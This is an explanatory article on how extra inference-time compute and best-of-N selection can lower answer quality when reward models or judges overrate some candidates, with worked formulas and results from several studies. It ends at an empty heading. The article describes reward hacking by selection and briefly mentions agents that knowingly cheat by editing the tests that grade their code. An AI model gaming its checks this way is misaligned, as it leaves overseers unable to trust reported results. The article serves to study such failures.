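# How extra inference-time compute and best-of-n selection fail

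## How extra computation is spent on one answer

A large language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each token takes some computation. Whoever runs the model can therefore use more computation on a question by having the model write more before anyone sees the result. Researchers call this inference-time compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The extra computation usually helps, sometimes a great deal, but it can also produce a worse answer than one quick attempt would have.

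### Three ways to spend it

The simplest way to spend more computation on one answer is to let the model reason for longer. A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate steps, ends it with a special marker, and then answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a crude way to control the chain's length. Software lengthens the chain by suppressing the end marker, and can also append the word "Wait", which prompts the model to recheck what it has written. It shortens the chain by inserting the marker early, so the model has to answer from the reasoning it has written so far.

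Parallel sampling instead uses the extra computation to have the model answer the same question N times from scratch, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the answers differ. Each complete answer is called a candidate. In best-of-N selection, an evaluator (anything that scores or accepts candidates) scores all N, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

The remaining way to spend extra computation on an answer is guided revision or search. In self-refine, a well-known revision method, the model answers, a language model criticises the answer, and the model writes a new one based on both the original and the criticism. Search uses feedback on unfinished answers. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) describes a version in which the system scores partial solutions at intervals, drops the weaker ones and extends the rest.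 A mistaken score does more harm here than in best-of-N, because a good line of reasoning that the system drops halfway never becomes a candidate.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple loop in which a model revises a mathematical proof. The model writes in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each edit returns error messages and a list of what remains to prove. When the model submits, a separate program compares the proof with the original statement. If the proof fails, a language model condenses the transcript into verified progress and lessons from failed attempts, and the work continues from the current file. One accepted proof took 1,123 of these rounds. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the loop solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate mathematics competition, in a single run per problem.

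Studies disagree on whether revising an answer works better than starting again. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) finds no earlier work showing that off-the-shelf models reach better answers by revision than by parallel sampling, and cites several studies in which revision often brought no benefit. Moalla and colleagues, however, report that on five open mathematical problems, extending one attempt could be cheaper than starting another. The type of feedback probably explains much of the difference. A model criticizing its own draft may repeat the error that produced it, whereas an error message from Lean reliably shows that the proof fails to check. But five problems is a small sample, and the result depends on comparing cost rather than the number of attempts, because the work included in an attempt varies. The literature counts a run of the theorem-proving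 system Goedel-Architect as one attempt even though it allows up to 16 revisions of its plan, and does the same for another system, AxProverBase, which allows 50 rounds of work.

The labels also vary. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) puts iterative refinement and backtracking under "sequential" scaling and calls mixtures of parallel and sequential work "hybrid", a label that fits most serious systems.

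### What does the choosing

Evaluators come in several kinds, and they differ in what they know about the answer.

A reward model is a trained model that reads a question and an answer and returns one number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual recipe. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single score, and adjust the whole until the scores predict the marks. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

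1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that people prefer A about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters: adding ten to both scores changes nothing. A reward model therefore estimates which answer people would like better, and correctness enters only so far as the people who did the marking noticed it.

A verifier accepts or rejects an answer. Unit tests verify code by running it on known inputs and checking the outputs, proof checkers verify formal mathematics, and answer keys verify answers to exam questions. A judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or compare several. Often it is the same model that wrote the candidates. Judging can take as much compute as answering. For example, grading each of 128 candidates three times and averaging the marks takes 384 more model calls.

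Majority voting needs no evaluator. The system extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one. This suits questions with short answers that a program can match, such as numbers, but is awkward for essays or software patches, where candidates rarely match.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to use an evaluator. It compares models that learn by imitating successful reasoning with methods that learn or search using a reward signal, which can be a yes-or-no check or a trained scorer. As the token budget H and the training data grow together, the methods with a reward signal outperform imitation by a margin of order √H. The proof assumes that the base model's solutions to a given problem vary widely in the reward they earn, and that the model has a fair chance of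 producing a solution that earns more than its average reward. Both assumptions held for the models examined in the paper.

But the signal has to be good. An evaluator returns a proxy score, while the user wants true quality, meaning an answer that is correct or useful. A proof checker's score matches true quality very closely, but a reward model's or judge's score may not.

### Coverage and the selection gap

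Suppose that one attempt at a question succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one candidate is correct, known as coverage, is then

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model has a probability of p = 0.05 of answering a question correctly, ten candidates give coverage of about 0.40, and a hundred give about 0.99. Most of the method's appeal is that a model that usually fails on a single attempt will almost always produce at least one correct answer in a hundred, with no retraining and with the attempts run in parallel.

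A correct candidate helps the user only if the system selects it. Of the hundred candidates, about five are correct. A perfect verifier would return a correct one whenever there was one. A system that picked at random would be right 5% of the time, the same as if it had sampled once, but would use a hundred times the compute. The selection gap is coverage (the probability that at least one candidate is correct) minus the accuracy of the returned answer, so it is about 0.94 for the random picker and zero for the perfect verifier.

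On a benchmark, researchers average coverage over many problems and call the result pass@N. They have to estimate p for each problem, and plugging the observed success rate into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average. The standard method is to draw more than N samples and calculate the share of all possible groups of N that contain at least one correct sample. For instance, if one of 20 samples is correct, half of all groups of ten include it, so the estimate for N = 10 is 0.50, compared with 0.40 from plugging in the observed rate.

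### Repeated sampling in 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that a weak model given many attempts can solve more problems than a stronger system given one. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with unit tests that decide whether a fix works. Coverage, the share of issues solved by at least one attempt, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Repeated attempts with the weaker model could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in all, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. However, these results relied on the benchmark's own tests to pick the winning fix, and a developer with a new bug may have no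 such tests.

Brown and colleagues also tested repeated sampling without a verifier. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style word problems, and selected answers by majority vote, by reward model, or by a vote weighted with reward scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the selection method that improved most only went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy. The selection gap, the difference between coverage and accuracy, therefore widened from about 42 points to 57.

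The selection methods missed the rare correct answers even though these usually came from sound reasoning that an evaluator could have recognised, not from lucky guesses. To check this, the team read 105 chains of reasoning that ended in the right answer on an easier set of grade-school problems, and over 90% were sound.

Those models are old and small, but the gap persists in newer ones. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) drew up to 16 candidates from Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on coding and tool-use tasks. Coverage kept rising, but accuracy stayed below it whether answers were selected by voting, by the models themselves or by GPT-5 as an outside evaluator. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agentic tasks, Buvanesh and colleagues note that making five attempts instead of one raises coverage by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.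 Perfect selection could add no more than that, and they did not test how much of it a real selector would recover from those two models. They did test selection on two much smaller models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, using mathematics, code and puzzles. Even with their improved scoring method, selected accuracy levelled off on average 14.3 points below the coverage of 128 candidates. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that selection, not coverage, determines the accuracy people get, because most uses of a language model have no sound verifier.

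### Where a machine can check the answer

Selecting a correct answer is easiest in formal mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and a checker accepts the proof only if it establishes the identical statement without extra assumptions. The selection gap is practically zero because the checker identifies any successful attempt. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

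Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the 3% score separately from further attempts with Astra, which had larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
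| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra settled Problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so extra attempts gained nothing there. Repetition helped on Problems 548 and 571. If the true success rate is one in three, a single attempt will probably fail, but three attempts will produce at least one proof about 70% of the time. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per settled conjecture. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per settled conjecture.

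Astra also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, about three each, and settled none. A conjecture that Astra could settle one time in twenty would remain unsettled after three attempts 86% of the time. The failures therefore show that these conjectures are not easy for Astra, but not how many it would settle with a hundred attempts at each. Budgets and set-ups also differed too much to plot a proper curve of coverage against N. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, counting solutions from anyone. Many of these came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The solutions were not produced under a common budget, so the count is not comparable with the 3%.

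Without a proof checker to verify answers, the system can fail at several points. During generation, candidates can share a mistake, or reasoning can continue after it stops helping. During evaluation, answers can score high because of the evaluator's errors, wrong answers can pass the check, revisions can be fitted to one evaluator, and the evaluator can favor longer answers. The system can also stop too early or too late, or answer a question when it should have abstained.

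## Why choosing the highest score can lower quality

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, and a larger N produces more of both kinds. If most of the top-scoring candidates end up being overrated ones as N grows, extra samples lower the quality of the answer the user gets.

Reward hacking by selection occurs when true quality falls as N grows because selection favors outputs that the evaluator mistakenly scores highly. The model's weights do not change. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define this formally in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their definition covers any selection method with a setting, such as N, where higher values raise the average proxy score and move outputs further from what the model would ordinarily write. Hacking occurs if, beyond some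 value of that setting, average true quality is lower than it was at that value, even though the proxy score keeps rising. They call the largest such value the hacking threshold.

Under this definition, poor selection alone is not reward hacking. In the Llama-3 experiment by Brown and colleagues, the selection gap grew, but the selection method that improved most still became slightly more accurate, so its result was not reward hacking.

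The term "reward hacking" more often describes something a model learns in training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an agent that learned to earn a high score in a racing video game without completing the course. Training had changed the agent's weights to favour that behaviour. People also use the term for an agent that knowingly cheats, for instance by editing the tests that grade its code. Best-of-N involves neither learning nor intent. The model draws every candidate from the same distribution without seeing any scores, so setting N back to 1 removes the problem.

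Khalaf and colleagues compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. This explains why the winning score tends to be too high, but an inflated score does not by itself mean a worse answer. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve. On average, the winning score's lead over the mean is then half error and half real quality, so quality keeps rising as N grows. For quality to fall, answers at the very top of the ranking must be worse than those slightly below them.

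### Quality by rank

Suppose the model writes a huge number of candidates for one question and we rank them by score. A candidate's score quantile, u, is the share of candidates that score below it, so u = 0.99 marks the 99th percentile. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at quantile u.

A single random candidate is equally likely to fall at any quantile between 0 and 1. Best-of-N draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest quantile. That highest quantile lies below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, N u^(N−1). The average true quality of the returned answer, V(N), is therefore the average of Q with that density as the weight:

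V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Whether or Where?* as the basis for their theory of reward hacking by selection. Khalaf and colleagues had used an earlier form of it. With N = 1 the weight is flat, so V(1) is the average quality of a random candidate. As N grows, the weight moves towards the top of the ranking. With N = 64, the chance that every candidate falls below the 99th percentile is 0.99^64, or about 0.53, so the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about 47% of the time.

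The identity holds when the candidates are independent draws from the same distribution and no two scores tie, whatever causes the evaluator's mistakes. Pass/fail checks need separate treatment because they give every accepted candidate the same score. The identity also shows that only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score or rescaling them all to between 0 and 1 doesn't change the returned answer.

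A constructed example shows how a small defect can take over. Suppose that candidates below the median score have a quality of 0.5, those from the median to the 99th percentile have 0.8, and those in the top 1% have 0.2. The last group might be wrong answers written in a style that the evaluator greatly overrates. The integral becomes

V(N) = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.99^N − 0.3 × 0.5^N.

| N | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% of scores | Average quality, V(N) |
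|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.644 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.761 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.711 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.515 |
| 256 | 92.4% | 0.246 |

The first few samples help because they make it unlikely that every candidate falls in the bottom half. By N = 5 that chance is only 3%. A sixth sample raises quality by about 0.0047 by reducing that chance further, but lowers it by about 0.0057 by making a winner from the top 1% more likely. Quality therefore peaks at N = 5, and from N = 30 onwards best-of-N does worse than a single sample.

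An ordinary test of this evaluator would barely reveal the defect. If the top 1% of candidates had a quality of 0.8, like those just below them, the average quality of all candidates would rise only from 0.644 to 0.650. If quality is the chance that an answer is correct, the repaired evaluator would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one 66.5% of the time instead of 65.1%. But at N = 64, it would return answers with a quality of 0.8 instead of 0.515.

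Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more sample:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The factor u^N is the chance that the current winner is below quantile u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new sample lands above it. Their product is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of adding a sample at N = 99 depends mostly on how Q changes around the 99th percentile. If Q never falls as the score rises, more samples never lower V. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V does the same as N grows, and the best N is the first at which another sample doesn't increase V.

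### How the size of errors shapes the result

Whether Q falls near the top depends on how the evaluator errs. Gui and colleagues begin with a simple model in which the score equals quality plus an error independent of quality. They assume that quality has an upper limit and that some candidates come arbitrarily close to it. The outcome at very large N then depends on the error's upper tail, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

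Suppose that half the candidates are right, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. One candidate scores 5, so the error in its score is 4 if it is right and 5 if it is wrong. The chance that it is right depends on how much more common an error of 4 is than an error of 5. The table gives this chance for three common distributions of the error: a Gaussian (the bell curve) with standard deviation 1, a Laplace distribution with scale 1, and a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which produces very large errors much more often than the other two.

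| Score | Chance of being right: Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.4% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73.1% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73.1% | 60.1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73.1% | 51.0% |

A right answer needs a smaller error than a wrong one to reach the same high score, and Gaussian errors become rare so quickly as they grow that the smaller error is far more likely. A higher score is therefore always better evidence of a right answer, and best-of-N keeps improving towards the best quality available, though slowly. When quality varies by degree, the remaining shortfall eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N), so going from 100 samples to 10,000 removes only about 29% of it.

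With Laplace errors, an error of 4 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as an error of 5, and the ratio is the same for errors of 99 and 100. Beyond a certain point, a higher score adds no evidence of higher quality, so V(N) levels off between the average quality of a random candidate and the best quality available.

Student-t errors are heavy-tailed, meaning their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. At extreme scores, an error of 99 is hardly more likely than an error of 100, so the score gives almost no information about quality. As N grows, the average quality of the answer best-of-N selects therefore returns to that of a random candidate. If any N did better than that average, some finite N must be the best. For answers that are equally likely to be right or wrong, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and between 22 and 24 with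 5. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes these numbers.

Under independence, more samples never hurt if the error distribution, such as a Gaussian or Laplace, has a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. For any other error distribution, Gui and colleagues prove that there is a case with right-or-wrong answers in which, over some range, a higher score indicates a lower chance of being right. Even if only one error in a million is heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, best-of-N eventually does no better on average than picking a sample at random, though only at an enormous N.

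These results concern the tail of the errors, and a heavy tail in the scores alone does not predict a decline. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers produce most of the extreme scores, best-of-N can keep improving even when the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed.

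### When bad answers get the most erratic scores

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that an evaluator's errors are independent of answer quality. The evaluator might score clear, sound answers consistently but give confused ones erratic scores, mostly low and occasionally very high. Best-of-N can then do worse than choosing at random, even if the errors are Gaussian.

Suppose again that half the candidates are right. Right answers have scores centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have scores centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A candidate that scores 2 has a 69% chance of being right, but the chance falls to 60% at a score of 3, 37% at 4 and 12% at 5. It falls because the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, so wrong answers produce more of the very high scores despite their lower average.

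Gui and colleagues prove a general version. Let the error be Gaussian with a standard deviation σ(r) that depends on the answer's quality r. The logarithm of the probability density at a score s is then, apart from a constant,

−(s − r)² / (2σ(r)²) − log σ(r).

At very high scores the s² term dominates, and it depends on quality only through σ(r), the size of the scoring errors at quality r. A good answer's advantage is in a term proportional to s, which becomes negligible by comparison. Extreme scores therefore come almost entirely from the quality level with the largest errors, and V(N) converges to that level as N grows. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually selects worse answers on average than random choice does. The theorem requires σ to vary continuously with quality and to have a single maximum.

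The outcome depends on which answers have the largest errors, not just on whether error size varies with quality. If errors are largest on the best answers, then by the same theorem best-of-N converges to the best quality. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with equally large errors on the best and worst answers, extreme positive scores still favoured the best, because the terms in s² cancelled, leaving only the smaller advantage from higher quality.

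Yano and colleagues independently reach the same conclusion for right and wrong answers with Gaussian scores. A second sample helps if right answers have the higher average, but at large N the group with the wider spread wins. The highest of N scores from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N). Setting this equal for the two groups gives an estimate of where the top wrong answer catches up with the top right one:

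N* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)].

With the averages and spreads in the example above, N* is about 7. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.25 raises N* to nearly 3,000. The formula is rough at small N, and it marks a crossover, not the exact best N. Still, a modest difference in spread can decide whether a budget of 64 is safe.

Yano and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers in real data, using six reward models to score a collection with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had the higher average score, while wrong answers often had the larger variance. This fits the theory's warning pattern, but variance describes the whole spread of scores, and best-of-N depends on the highest ones. Gui and colleagues examined the highest scores directly and found that failures there were rare and occurred only in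 code generation.

Choosing the highest score can also fail when an evaluator's errors average zero at every level of quality, if the size of those errors varies with quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator scores unusually good and unusually bad answers perfectly, but makes normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones. The highest scores then come mostly from middling answers, because a large error on one of them is more common than an exceptionally good answer.

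### Why a finite test cannot clear a larger N

A developer can measure V(N) directly by generating a pool of, say, 256 candidates for each of many questions with known answers. Ranking each pool by score gives an estimate of V at every N up to 256. If V rises over that whole range, selection worked on those questions up to N = 256, but quality may not keep rising up to N = 1,000.

Consider two evaluators whose quality curves agree everywhere except in the top one in 10,000 scores. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the most by which their results can differ is the probability that at least one candidate lands in that region,

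1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N.

At N = 64 the difference is at most 0.0064, which a developer could easily mistake for noise, but at N = 10,000 it can reach 0.63. Halving the share of candidates with bad scores roughly doubles the N at which the damage appears. Gui and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. For any measured quality curve, pool size and margin of error, another curve stays within that margin of the first up to that pool size and later returns to the average for random selection.

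With heavy-tailed errors, quality may not start to fall until N is very large. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the advantage over random choice eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν). At N = 512, that factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. In simulations with ν = 30, quality was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall back.

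A fall in the curve is not conclusive either, because the curve can rise again. In the constructed example, suppose that quality recovers to 0.8 in the top one in 10,000 scores. V(N) then peaks at N = 5, drops to 0.26 at N = 256 and climbs back to 0.58 at N = 10,000. This contradicts Khalaf and colleagues' claim that V(N) can turn at most once for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that V has no more turns than Q, so V is guaranteed to turn at most once only if Q does. Their curve for a whole benchmark averages over questions, and it can turn several times even if the curve for each question turns only once.

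Going beyond the tested N therefore requires an assumption about the tail above the pool's highest score. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting how quickly poor answers become rarer as the score rises, which can reveal a heavy tail sooner than an average would. But the plot also ends at the pool's highest score, and they advise against extrapolating a rising curve past it.

### Distance from the base model

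Another way to reduce the risk is to limit how far selection changes the model's output. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability that best-of-N returns an answer with the probability that the base model writes it. The divergence is the average logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, taken over the answers that best-of-N returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

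The quantile argument gives a formula. The winner's quantile has density N u^(N−1), while a random candidate's has density 1, so the divergence between them is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u over winning quantiles. The average of log u for the winner is −1/N, which gives

log N − (N − 1)/N.

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, log N − (N−1)/N, gives 0.81 nats at N = 5, 3.17 at N = 64 and 4.55 at N = 256. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which the evaluator prefers. Best-of-64 returns the preferred answer almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the base model already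 gave that answer half the time.

The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the true divergence is at most 2N(N − 1)δ below the formula's value. With N = 64 and a δ of one in a million, the gap is under 0.01 nats. One-word answers usually won't meet this condition, though long answers can come close.

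Whether or not the formula is exact, it depends only on N, not on the evaluator. In the constructed example, it gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 for both the defective evaluator and the repaired one, but the answers selected have a quality of 0.515 with the defective evaluator and 0.8 with the repaired one. The divergence measures how much selection has changed the output, but not whether the output got better or worse.

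Kwa and colleagues show that a high score doesn't guarantee better quality, even when the KL divergence from the base model is close to zero. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to earn a high score from a reward model. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty proportional to this divergence, hoping to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. But if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence with no more true quality than the base model. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

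The proof constructs such a model by leaving the base model's behaviour almost unchanged and making a few extremely overrated answers slightly more common. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A new model that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score more than ten points higher at a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If the new model instead produces scores above a million, once in 100,000 answers, the average rises just as much at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The higher the scores, the less often the new model has to produce them for the same gain. Scores that are rarer under the base model add more to the divergence each time they are produced, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their rarity. For heavy-tailed scores, this logarithm grows much more slowly than the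 scores themselves, so the divergence can shrink towards zero. If true quality is light-tailed, it cannot improve much at such a small divergence.

By the theorem, such models exist, but training will not necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow during training, possibly with real gains in quality. Best-of-N cannot reach these extreme examples at ordinary values of N, because it can multiply the probability of any answer by at most N, and the first example above multiplies the probability of overrated answers by ten million.

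A second result in the paper is closer to best-of-N because it involves filtering answers instead of training a model. Only answers that score above a threshold are accepted, and the threshold is then raised. If errors in the score are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with it, the average quality of accepted answers returns to that of the base model. The same happens in Gui and colleagues' heavy-tailed case. If errors are independent of quality, their tail thins out fast enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

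Kwa and colleagues note that developers can prevent catastrophic Goodhart in training by using a bounded reward, since no rare answer can then score high enough to raise the average by itself. This precaution has no effect on best-of-n selection, because compressing the scores into a bounded range preserves their order and the overrated candidate still wins.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to have heavy-tailed scores. Their scores for tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model, were mostly close to Gaussian, although one set of scores for random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. The search covered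 only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that true quality fell when developers optimised hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because errors depend on quality, since light-tailed errors independent of quality should not have caused the fall. They leave open two other explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavy-tailed errors.

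## When the loss appears, and selection rules that limit it

Researchers observed this loss before they had a theory of it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to estimate whether a solution to a grade-school problem was correct, and used its scores to choose among sampled solutions. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the drop to long searches finding wrong solutions that the model scores highly. They got better results when several top-ranked solutions voted on the answer, with about 3 to 5 voting out of 100 samples, or about 30 out of 3,200.

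Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Human ratings of thousands of selected answers would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters. The team trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, selected answers with a proxy, and scored the winners with the gold model. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed the curve

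d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so the decline is slow. If the gain peaked at N = 64, the curve would return to zero only at nearly 900,000 samples. Larger proxies did better, but the experiment measures agreement with another reward model, which has errors of its own.

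### Losses in code generation

Gui and colleagues looked for the effect in answers that a program can mark right or wrong. They used PPE, a public collection from 2024 with 32 answers per question, written by four language models. The questions cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises. Thirteen reward models scored the answers in all five tasks, giving 65 pairings of reward model and task.

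For each pairing, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to a question with that of all 32. The top four were right at least as often in 59 pairings and less often in the other six, all of which were on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | How often it ranks a right program above a wrong one | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
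| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |

Eurus-RM-7B is the only one of the 65 with a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. It peaks at N = 2, and the 95% interval for its loss by N = 32 runs from 1.8 to 10.0 points. Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B do harm from the second sample on, so a user would have done better to take a single answer. Large size did not prevent the harm, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters.

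An ordinary ranking test on MBPP+ would have exposed the six real failures, because their reward models ranked programs about as well as chance, or worse (second column). In theory, an evaluator can also rank answers well on average and still misjudge the highest-scoring ones. In a simulation by Gui and colleagues, an evaluator ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet the quality of the answers it selected still fell after N = 32.

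A direct comparison supports this. Gui and colleagues split each pairing's questions into two halves and checked which warning signs in one half predicted that a lower N would help in the other. Poor accuracy among the top-scoring answers predicted this with an AUC of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. A lower N clearly helped in only nine of the 130 halves, which is too few to show which of two good predictors is better.

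The damage also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four were right 13.0 points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also helped with some generators and hurt with others. If a developer replaces the generator, an N that was safe may therefore become unsafe, even if the evaluator and the task stay the same.

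The wrong programs that scored highest parsed more often than other wrong programs, were more likely to define the requested function and were about 13% longer. These are correlations in a shared pool of answers, so they do not establish which features raised the reward models' scores.

### A failure caused by the input format

Gui and colleagues also tested larger pools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none of the four showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy with one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at N = 4 and fell 6.0 points by N = 256.

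The obvious explanation is that a reward model cannot judge an answer without its question. A test of this explanation kept the usual conversation format but replaced the question with "[Question omitted]" or with a question from a different problem.

| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 (95% interval), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
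| Answer alone | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The placeholder gave Tulu no more information about the problem than the answer alone did, yet the clear decline disappeared, so the missing question cannot be the whole explanation. In the answer-only test, the software had also presented the answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's, a format that is rare in reward models' training data. That change may well have caused the failure, although the experiment does not isolate it. A preference for long answers doesn't explain the decline, because the answers Tulu scored highest were slightly shorter than the rest. A small error in the code that calls the reward model can introduce a fault like this.

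### Newer reward models

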